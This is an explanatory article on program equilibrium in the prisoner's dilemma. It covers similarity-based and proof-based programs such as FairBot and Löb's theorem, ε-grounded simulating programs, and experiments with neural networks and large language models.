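This condition means that errors just below the threshold must be at least as common as errors a little further down. Suppose the errors have a single most likely value, the mode, and become steadily rarer away from it, and that every interval has some chance of containing the error. Then the condition holds for every x exactly when θ is at or below the mode, so the equilibria are the pairs of equal thresholds no higher than the mode. If the errors are normally distributed, they fall below the mode half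 the time, so the policies cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

The lowest benefit at which full cooperation survives uniform errors is 2. With normal errors and a benefit of 3, the same comparison allows a threshold up to about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. At the highest such threshold, each policy cooperates about 96% of the time and each player earns about 1.91.

Players cannot reach the last 4%. If errors have no upper bound, a policy with a finite threshold sometimes defects against an exact copy. Full cooperation would require both policies to cooperate whatever they observe, and either player could then gain by always defecting. Making the errors smaller does not help, because rescaling leaves the game unchanged. Players can still lower their thresholds by an amount comparable to the noise. Without noise, two thresholds of exactly 0 sustain full cooperation.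 Any amount of normally distributed noise removes that guarantee and lowers each player's payoff by at least 0.09, although most of the payoff remains.

An appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* considers a cruder kind of error, in which each player tries to make the other's policy observe a difference of 0. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability k, the other errors are uniform, and the thresholds are at the top of their range. A player who defects gets 3 when the attempt succeeds, or 3k on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperation therefore survives if k is at most 2/3. Similarly, if CliqueBot always recognises its copies, it can mistake up to 2/3 of impostors for copies and still sustain cooperation.

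### Fair outcomes and learned policies

A suitable measure of difference between policies can support every outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff, even if the measure takes only the values 0 and 1. It can count one particular pair of policies as similar and every departure from that pair as different. The two policies need not resemble each other in any ordinary sense, so the measure can support outcomes that favour one player, as reading the full code can.

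More natural measures exclude them. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, a policy looks at least as similar to its own copy as to any other policy, and a player can play any strategy while looking as different as possible. In games like this prisoner's dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on must then give both players the same payoff. Roughly, this is because a player with a lower payoff could submit a copy of the other's policy.

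Finding these equilibria by trial and error is harder. The researchers trained neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. When two randomly initialised networks took turns adapting to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. Cooperating with similar policies benefits a network only if its opponent already does the same, and neither network was likely to start doing so by chance.

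The researchers then gave each network preliminary training to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. After this, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, a little over halfway from defection to cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully at the end of the preliminary training, but cooperated less once they began to adapt to each other.

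### Language models and similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine large language models on the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, that both agents saw this figure, and that each was trying to maximise its own points. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times.

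When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. When it gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. GPT-4o randomised throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

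Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of cases, and its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. With ten samples, a figure like 70% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large. But when the prompt also named a test that the score supposedly came from, the model's cooperation instead rose steadily with the score.

The models' written reasoning explains much of this. Many treated the score s as the chance that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise decide independently. Cooperating then gains an expected 2s and gives up 1, so it is the better choice when s is above 50%. A few assumed that an agent that did not match them would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defection is the better reply to either action, and that a similar agent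 would see this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 argued the same at a score of 100%. When the benefit was larger, models began to cooperate at lower scores, as expected from the calculation, and three of them cooperated almost fully from scores of 10% to 30% upwards.

The prompt's wording affected cooperation in ways the calculation cannot explain. When the prompt gave the agents' percentage difference instead of their similarity, which conveys the same information, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not cooperate at all. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

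These models are belief-driven agents. In a difference game, a player who submits a less cooperative policy increases the difference that the other policy observes, but in the experiment the score is fixed before the model chooses. If a designer secretly replaced a cooperating model with one that always defects, the opponent would still see "90%" and cooperate, and the designer would get a higher payoff. The results therefore show how models respond to a score, but not that their designers would have a reason to keep them cooperative.

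A score based on the models' actual behaviour might work better, but only if it measured something relevant. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests. Seven were established tests of traits such as moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, one tested behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, and two consisted of random die rolls or coin tosses. The choice of test had little effect. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the scores came from the random tests. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

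The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from four of the tests and had the models play one another. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models' answers agreed so rarely that the models nearly always defected. They averaged 1.02 points, where mutual defection scores 1 and mutual cooperation scores 2. The average rose to 1.62 when each model instead judged similarity by reading the other's answers and explanations. The models rated one another as far more alike than their answers were, so an agent that relies on such ratings might cooperate with a program merely because its explanations resemble the agent's own.

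## Prove that the opponent cooperates

Similarity is only indirect evidence of what an opponent will do. The proof-based FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can express statements about programs by assigning each program a number.

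FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot because a reliable proof system cannot prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. The hard case is FairBot against another FairBot.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots play each other, each finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This is surprising because each cooperates only after finding such a proof, so it seems that both searches must fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and none of them got it right at first.

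The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "φ has a proof". Löb's theorem states that

if the system proves □φ → φ, then it also proves φ.

According to the theorem, the system can prove the condition "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. The condition looks harmless because we would like to assert it of every statement.

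*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the theorem to two FairBots with different code, a result it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. A proof of A makes the second FairBot cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. The system can see this from their code, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
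2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of each part.
3. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both programs cooperate, so the system proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

The proof exists, so both searches succeed.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed to be equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then the system can also prove that ψ has a proof, and from these two facts it can derive φ. So φ has a proof, and by the theorem's condition φ is true. This shows that if ψ has a proof, then φ is true. That conditional is equivalent to ψ, so the argument proves ψ, and φ follows.

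The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. The same argument then shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, although their default is to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, so the two must play opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

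### Searches of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Suppose FairBot checks only proofs of at most k characters, and let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on k. If the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Taking p(k) to be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" shows that two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

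The proof fits within the limit because a single argument covers every k. That argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. Doubling k therefore doubles the space available but adds only one binary digit to the proof. The system must also be able to verify, in few enough characters, that a proof exists. Critch expected the number of characters needed to grow in proportion to the length of the proof being verified. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much weaker bound for a specific system, in which the number grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in that length. This bound is sufficient because the argument only needs to verify very short proofs.

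The two programs can have different limits. Critch shows that, for some threshold r, programs with limits m and n cooperate whenever both limits exceed r. Their code can also differ, provided that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and searches further when the other's code is longer. The longer search is necessary because a proof about a program must name the program, which takes more characters when its code contains larger numbers.

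If one program's search is too short, that program defects. No valid proof can then show that it cooperates, so the other program defects as well. Both earn 0 instead of 2, but neither earns −1. The theorems show that a sufficient limit exists but not how large it is, and checking every possible proof up to that limit would be impractical. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes mathematically and verified them in the proof checker Lean, but never ran their proof-based programs.

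### What a valid proof guarantees

A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. If FairBot's system is sound and FairBot cooperates, its opponent cooperates too. FairBot therefore never earns −1, and Barasz and colleagues call such a program *unexploitable*. The same property makes two FairBots a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program either cooperates and earns at most 2, or defects, in which case FairBot defects and the player earns 0.

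FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

The second test needs a formal system stronger than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof fails. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so proving that a search will fail requires proving that the system is consistent, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom for the second test.

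### Proofs about misread code

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes access to the full source code as the limiting case of the partial information that real agents have about each other. When access is imperfect, FairBot's proof may be about the wrong program. If player 1 displays FairBot's code but runs DefectBot, player 2's FairBot correctly proves that the displayed program cooperates, so it cooperates and earns −1.

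Random misreading causes a further difficulty because the opponent may misread too. Suppose each FairBot has a small chance of receiving a damaged copy of the other's code. If each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate whatever copy the other receives, neither will find one, since some kinds of damage make a FairBot defect. Both therefore always defect, however rare the damage is.

The designer can avoid this by having FairBot look for a proof that the opponent cooperates *if it reads correctly*. Löb's argument still works for this weaker statement. Misreading then has the same effect as it does for CliqueBot. If FairBot misreads another FairBot and defects with probability m, each player loses 2m, so a small error rate causes only a small loss. The pair remains an equilibrium as long as no defecting program is misread as a provably cooperative one more often than CliqueBot's condition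 allows.

However, the two programs are vulnerable to different errors. Damage to a programmer's comment makes CliqueBot defect but doesn't affect FairBot's proof. One wrong character can also turn DefectBot's instruction to defect into an instruction to cooperate, which is enough to make FairBot cooperate. CliqueBot would cooperate only if the damage happened to reproduce CliqueBot's own text.

### Weighing the candidates

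Duclaux and colleagues adapt FairBot to cases where its view of the opponent's program leaves several candidates. Their version receives a belief from a transparency map, adds up the probabilities of the candidates that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call the *caution parameter*. For example, if the belief assigns 70% to FairBot, 10% to CooperateBot and 20% to DefectBot, the total is 80%, so the program cooperates if α is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

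If the probabilities are accurate and the counted candidates do cooperate, a program with α = 0.8 earns at least 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 on average when it cooperates. But it can now be exploited, because it can meet one of the candidates that defect, or a poor transparency map can assign a high probability to the wrong program.

An opponent may defect even if the program has identified it correctly. The proofs show what each candidate does when it is certain whom it faces, but the real opponent is uncertain too. Suppose both players start with α = 0.5 and cooperate, and player 2 then raises its program's α to 1. If player 1's program cannot see this change, it still cooperates. Player 2's program would cooperate if it were certain that it faced player 1's program, but it assigns a small probability to facing DefectBot, so it defects and earns 3. In the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, all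 programs share the same α, so no player can deviate in this way.

### Eight programs at varying transparency

The experiments use eight programs and the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used here.

| Program | Cooperates if |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| TitForTatBot | the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| OBot | the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
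| DBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| EBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| FairBot | it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | it finds no proof that the opponent defects against it |

The researchers computed every equilibrium, including those in which players randomise over programs. They also simulated *replicator dynamics*, in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average.

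Under full transparency, the equilibria form three groups. Players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. The third is a single equilibrium in which both players randomise over CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, cooperate with each other in 11 cases out of 18, and earn 1.50. FairBot has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. It can share the population with CooperateBot, for example, but CooperateBot's share cannot exceed two thirds, because above that share DefectBot would earn more than 2. All 1,000 simulated populations started from random mixtures and ended in full cooperation.

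For partial transparency, the researchers needed a measure of how easily a program might be confused with another. They used two. The *behavioural* distance between two programs is the number of opponents, out of the eight, against which they act differently. The *syntactic* distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger. If the opponent submits p, the belief assigns each candidate q a probability proportional to

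exp(−d(p, q)/T),

where d is the distance and T controls how blurred the view is. As T falls to 0, the belief settles on the true program, and as T grows, all eight become equally likely.

To compare the two families of maps, the researchers define a *transparency level* t. Draw an opponent B at random from the eight programs, and then draw a program S from the belief that B produces. The transparency level is

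t = 1 − H(B | S)/log₂ 8,

where H(B | S) is the average uncertainty about B, in bits, that remains after seeing S. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so t is the fraction of those 3 bits that S removes. At t = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, which is the uncertainty of choosing among roughly three equally likely programs.

The researchers varied transparency, t, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each of the six caution levels from 0.5 up, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at some transparency level and remains one at every higher level.

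| Caution α | Lowest t with full cooperation, behavioural | Lowest t with full cooperation, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural maps and α = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. Programs with α = 1 need full transparency to cooperate, because any blurring leaves some probability that the opponent is DefectBot. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ends there once full cooperation is possible.

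Below the threshold, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges in the behavioural family: t = 0.03 at α = 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at α = 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at α = 0.9. In these ranges, the shares of CupodBot, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot keep rising and falling in a cycle, and players cooperate about 20% of the time on average. A designer who tested only a few transparency levels could easily miss these ranges, or mistake a high point in the cycle for stable cooperation.

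### Which programs cooperate at the threshold

For behavioural maps at α = 0.8, the threshold does not mark the point at which two FairBots begin to cooperate, according to beliefs recomputed from the published outcomes for the eight programs. At t = 0.48, a FairBot facing its own copy assigns only about 73% probability to programs that provably cooperate with it, so it defects. Two TitForTatBots do cooperate, because each assigns about 84% probability to programs that pass its test.

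FairBot cooperates with TitForTatBot at t = 0.48, where its total is just above the 80% cut-off. At t = 0.47 the total is just below 80%, so FairBot defects while TitForTatBot still cooperates with it. A player could then earn 3 by switching from TitForTatBot to FairBot, which breaks the equilibrium. Two FairBots don't cooperate until t reaches about 0.58.

Partial transparency helps TitForTatBot. Under full transparency, OBot can exploit it, so two TitForTatBots are not in equilibrium, although other cooperative equilibria exist. At t = 0.48, when TitForTatBot faces OBot, it assigns only about 75% probability to programs that pass its test, so it defects. Two TitForTatBots are then in equilibrium.

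The thresholds also depend on the rule the programs use. Unless the view is completely blurred, the true opponent is always the most probable candidate, so a program that picked the most probable candidate would always identify its opponent. Two CliqueBots built this way could cooperate at t = 0.01. The thresholds therefore show how much blurring the α rule tolerates, not how much information cooperation requires. A real reading error could make the wrong candidate the most probable, which these maps never do.

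### Other programs and an open question about proofs

Duclaux and colleagues tested other sets of programs under full transparency. Removing CupodBot changed nothing important. Adding two "troll" programs reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation from 100% to 97.5%. One of the trolls defects only against FairBot, so FairBot earns 0 from it while DefectBot earns 3. Adding two more proof-based programs brought the share back to 100%. No comparable test exists for the partial-transparency thresholds.

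Some outcomes in the experiments also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. For example, DBot cooperates with any program that defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. To discover this, FairBot must prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of k symbols fails. A proof of this exists, but it may be longer than k symbols.

The length of the proof FairBot needs is tied to the length of the shortest proof that no contradiction can be derived in n symbols. Nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols exists. The main results assume that FairBot doesn't find the proof it needs and so defects against DBot and EBot. Under the opposite assumption, it cooperates with both, and about 96% of populations still reach full cooperation at full transparency, but the single threshold disappears under partial transparency. At the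 higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, but disappear in gaps just above those ranges.

The same problem affects PrudentBot, whose second test requires a proof that FairBot's search fails. If both tests use the same limit k, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself when that proof fits within k, and defects against both otherwise.

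### Belief instead of proof

The α rule still requires exact proofs about each candidate. Some researchers have tried to remove this requirement by having a program cooperate once it is confident enough that the others will.

Löb's theorem doesn't carry over from proof to confidence. Demski (2025) explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that someone can be nearly certain that their belief about x is accurate while considering x very unlikely. Two programs could each be confident that the other will defect, and both be right. Demski adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can be fragile even without probabilities, especially for general decision procedures, because small differences in the strength of the programs' proof systems can prevent it. But Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even when their formal systems contradict each other.

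A result known as Payor's lemma looks more promising. It states that

if the system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it also proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to mean that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. According to the lemma, if verifying this trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate, then everyone cooperates.

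If x is true, then □x → x is true, so a proof of x provides a proof of □x → x. By the lemma's condition, a proof of □x → x implies x. The system has therefore proved □x → x, and applying the condition again gives x. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof needs no self-referential sentence.

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, replaces "has a proof" with "has probability above p". The argument still works if two rules hold. Every provable statement must have probability above p, and if x provably implies y, then it must be provable that y has probability above p whenever x does. It is hard to find a consistent system that follows both rules and can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski conjectured that many such systems would allow some version of the lemma, but described the theorem as "only very limited evidence" for this.

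*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) argues that a known probabilistic logic follows both rules. In its application, members of a group require different levels of confidence before they cooperate, and everyone cooperates if the evidence satisfies the most cautious member. But the argument assumes that a statement has probability 1 only if it is provable. Demski pointed out a counterexample. In that logic, the sentence "This sentence has probability below 1" must receive probability 1, although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its intuitions.

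A reader of Kumar's post proposed a version for unreliable members, who cooperate only with some probability when their condition holds. Even if its assumptions were sound, it would show only that the system assigns cooperation a probability above some threshold. Demski noted that this is less closely tied to actual cooperation than a proof is. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes a FairBot based on Payor's lemma, but it uses exact proofs.

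LessWrong's reference entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility, and Demski had not found a working decision procedure by late 2025. Such a procedure would let programs cooperate without being certain of what their opponents' code implies. It would not correct errors in a program's copy of its opponent's code, because the program can be highly confident about code that its opponent isn't running.

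## Simulate the opponent

A program can run its opponent's code instead of proving something about it. Duclaux and colleagues regard a completed simulation as a kind of proof, because it establishes what the opponent does. They study proof-based programs, however, because two programs that simulate each other may never finish. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by sometimes acting without simulating its opponent. The calculations below assume that every simulation reports the right action, since errors can build up as one simulation copies another.

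### The ε-grounded FairBot

The program has two instructions:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program's code as its input, and play the action it returns.

Suppose two copies play each other. Player 1's copy may cooperate at once. If it doesn't, it runs player 2's copy, which may cooperate at once or run player 1's copy again, and so on. The chain reaches n nested simulations only if n copies in a row don't cooperate at once, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last copy in the chain cooperates, and every copy above it repeats that action, so both players always cooperate.

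The average number of nested simulations is

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε,

which is 9 at ε = 0.1 and 99 at ε = 0.01. Each player's program runs its own chain.

The program runs the opponent's code instead of comparing texts, so stray spaces and comments make no difference. Any hidden instruction to defect runs with the rest of the code and so affects the result.

Oesterheld published this program in 2018, but people had posted versions on online forums earlier. A 2013 comment contains one that an ordinary computer could run. Jessica Taylor's NicerBot also cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that gives the probability that a program will cooperate, even if that program uses the device too.

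### Choosing ε

Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates with probability c against the ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and player 1 earns

3[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

DefectBot has c = 0 and earns 3ε, while a program that always cooperates earns 2. If ε is below 2/3, player 1's payoff rises with c, so full cooperation is the best reply. If ε is exactly 2/3, every c earns 2. If ε is above 2/3, DefectBot earns more than a program that always cooperates. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium when ε is at most 2/3.

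The players need not choose the same ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) states that two such programs cooperate in equilibrium if neither probability exceeds 2/3 and at least one is positive. One player can therefore submit a program that always simulates, because the other player's program will eventually end the chain of simulations.

If simulations are accurate, two ε-grounded FairBots earn 2 each, whatever their ε. The choice of ε affects only how long they run and how much they lose to defectors.

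| ε | Average nested simulations between two FairBots | DefectBot's payoff against FairBot | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.67 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Halving a small ε halves the loss to DefectBot and roughly doubles the number of simulations.

The ε-grounded FairBot defects in proportion to how often its opponent defects. At ε = 0.1, it cooperates 95.5% of the time with an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. That opponent earns 1.915, which is 0.085 less than it would earn by always cooperating, and FairBot's player earns 1.895. CliqueBot would always defect against the same opponent, which would then earn −0.95.

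Like the proof-based FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. Filan finds this sad, but in their interview, episode *49* of AXRP, Oesterheld replies that an apparent CooperateBot may be part of a strategy. Its author may have picked it at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot and in which each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. Defecting against one program on the list gains 1 if the author submitted that program, but loses 3 if the author submitted the next one. If each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it, cooperating with all of them is best when 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, which again means ε is at most 2/3.

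This reason to cooperate with CooperateBot applies only if the bot's author might have thought of such a list. For a tournament, where Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of entries don't work, the advice is to exploit CooperateBots where possible.

### Strategies from repeated games

The ε-grounded FairBot resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and the opponent's action in each simulation corresponds to its last move.

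Oesterheld generalises this to other two-player games and to any repeated-game strategy that looks only at the opponent's last move. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and plays the strategy's response to the simulated action. In a game with several degrees of cooperation, for example, the program could respond with slightly more cooperation than the simulated action showed.

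The program inherits properties of the strategy, including its *exploitability*, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player who uses it. Suppose a repeated game ends with probability ε after each round, so it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. Against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round while the opponent gains 3, and then it defects. Dividing these payoffs by the average number of rounds gives −ε and 3ε. The payoffs are the same when the ε-grounded FairBot meets DefectBot, so the opponent earns 4ε more in both cases.

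Some well-known strategies need more information than one simulation provides. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. *Win-stay, lose-switch* repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it needs both players' last moves. A program could get this information by running several simulations, but then the chain of simulations may never end.

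### Why several simulations may never end

The same problem arises with two opponents. If a program simulates both with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, and each of those starts the same number on average. At ε = 0.1, the average number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.8 at each level and exceeds 350 at the tenth.

Let h be the probability that the program halts. It halts if it acts at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

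h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that h cannot exceed ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below one half. The program therefore halts only one time in nine at ε = 0.1 and one time in 99 at ε = 0.01. When ε is above one half, it always halts, but it usually acts without simulating any other program.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player dilemma from Cooper and colleagues, each player can either give 1 point to everyone, including themselves, or keep 2. If every program simulates a random opponent and copies its move, cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

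In other games, programs have to punish the right player. Cooper and colleagues describe one in which players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or keep 8 for themselves, while player 1 can transfer 3 points from either of them to the other. If player 1's program simulates only player 3's program and sees it defect, player 3 may be the original defector or may be punishing player 2 for defecting. Player 1's program cannot tell which of them to punish, and cooperation is not an equilibrium of programs that run only one simulation.

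### Ending all the simulations together

Cooper and colleagues avoid the halting problem by treating a program's random numbers as part of its input. Each program receives an endless list of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and it can pass a shortened copy of the list to the programs it simulates.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins

0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, …

The program looks for the first number below ε, which is 0.04. Three numbers come before it, so the program treats the current round as the fourth. To find the round 1 actions, it simulates every player's program, including its own, on the list that starts at 0.04. The first number on that list is below ε, so those programs act at once. For round 2 it uses the list that starts at 0.81, and for round 3 the list that starts at 0.35. It then plays its strategy's response to the full history, so it can use grim trigger or identify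 who defected first.

Each simulation receives a shorter list than the program that started it, and they all stop at the same number, so the process always ends. A program cannot detect that it is being simulated, because its shortened list looks like any other random list.

The programs repeat a lot of work unless they store results. With three players and nine earlier rounds, a program that recomputes everything makes 4⁹ − 1 = 262,143 calls, but only 27 of them are distinct. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without storage, the average running time is infinite for small ε. With storage, it grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, provided the strategies themselves run quickly.

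### Shared random numbers

If all the programs start from the same list, they simulate the same history. The program game then corresponds to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. For small enough ε, simulating programs can reach in equilibrium any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. The programs can also use the list to coordinate random choices, which Tennenholtz's programs cannot do.

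The programs must all observe the shared list as well as one another's code. Their designers have to agree on a public source of random numbers and on how to use it. They also have to agree to punish any program that uses private random numbers, because a simulation with different private numbers might show a different action from the one the program actually takes. Filan worries that this is a lot to coordinate on.

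Some disagreements do little harm. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, though they no longer correspond exactly to players in a repeated game. If they use different public lists, each program simulates a consistent history, but the histories differ, and the lists work no better than private ones.

This matters in an example from Cooper and colleagues, where three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

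- If all cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire lawyers, the first two defectors in numerical order, or the only one, get 14 each and everyone else gets 0.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.
- If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

Stopping a defector therefore requires both of the other pirates to hire lawyers at the same time.

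With a shared list, every program can cooperate until it sees a defection and then hire a lawyer. A program that starts to defect in some round gains 4 if that round is the real one, which has probability ε. Otherwise the others see the defection in their simulations and it loses 1. A program gains nothing on average by defecting if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/5.

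The list does not have to reach everyone every time. Suppose that with probability δ the programs unknowingly receive unrelated lists. This doesn't affect three cooperative programs, which cooperate whatever their lists contain. A defector gains at most 4 when the lists are unrelated and loses an average of 1 − 5ε when they match, so cooperation remains an equilibrium if

4δ ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − 5ε).

At ε = 0.1, the lists can fail to match one time in nine.

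### Private random numbers

If the programs share no list, each passes shortened copies of its own private list to its simulations. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is enough for a folk theorem in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. These include the prisoner's dilemma used here and the game in which player 1 must punish the right player, where full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

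The pirates' payoffs do not have this form, and full cooperation is not an equilibrium for them. Pirate 1 can submit a program that defects or cooperates depending on the number just after the one where its simulations stop. No simulation removes that number, so in each of the other pirates' simulated histories, pirate 1 defects either in every round or in none.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others then notices with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 earns at least 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 earns at least 10.66 on average. Pirate 1 would earn only 10 by cooperating, so neither response deters it from defecting, and neither does a mix of the two.

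Other simulating programs can sometimes do better. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and either returns $4 or keeps everything. Their programs with private lists cannot sustain the outcome in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4. But player 2 can submit a program that always returns $4. Player 1 can then simulate that program twice with independent random numbers and send the money only if it returns $4 both times.

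If player 2's program keeps everything with probability g, player 2 earns

(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is highest at g = 0. With only one simulation, player 2 would earn (1 − g)(2 + 4g) and could raise this from 2 to 2.25 by setting g = 1/4. Running two independent simulations is safe here because player 2's program does not simulate anyone.

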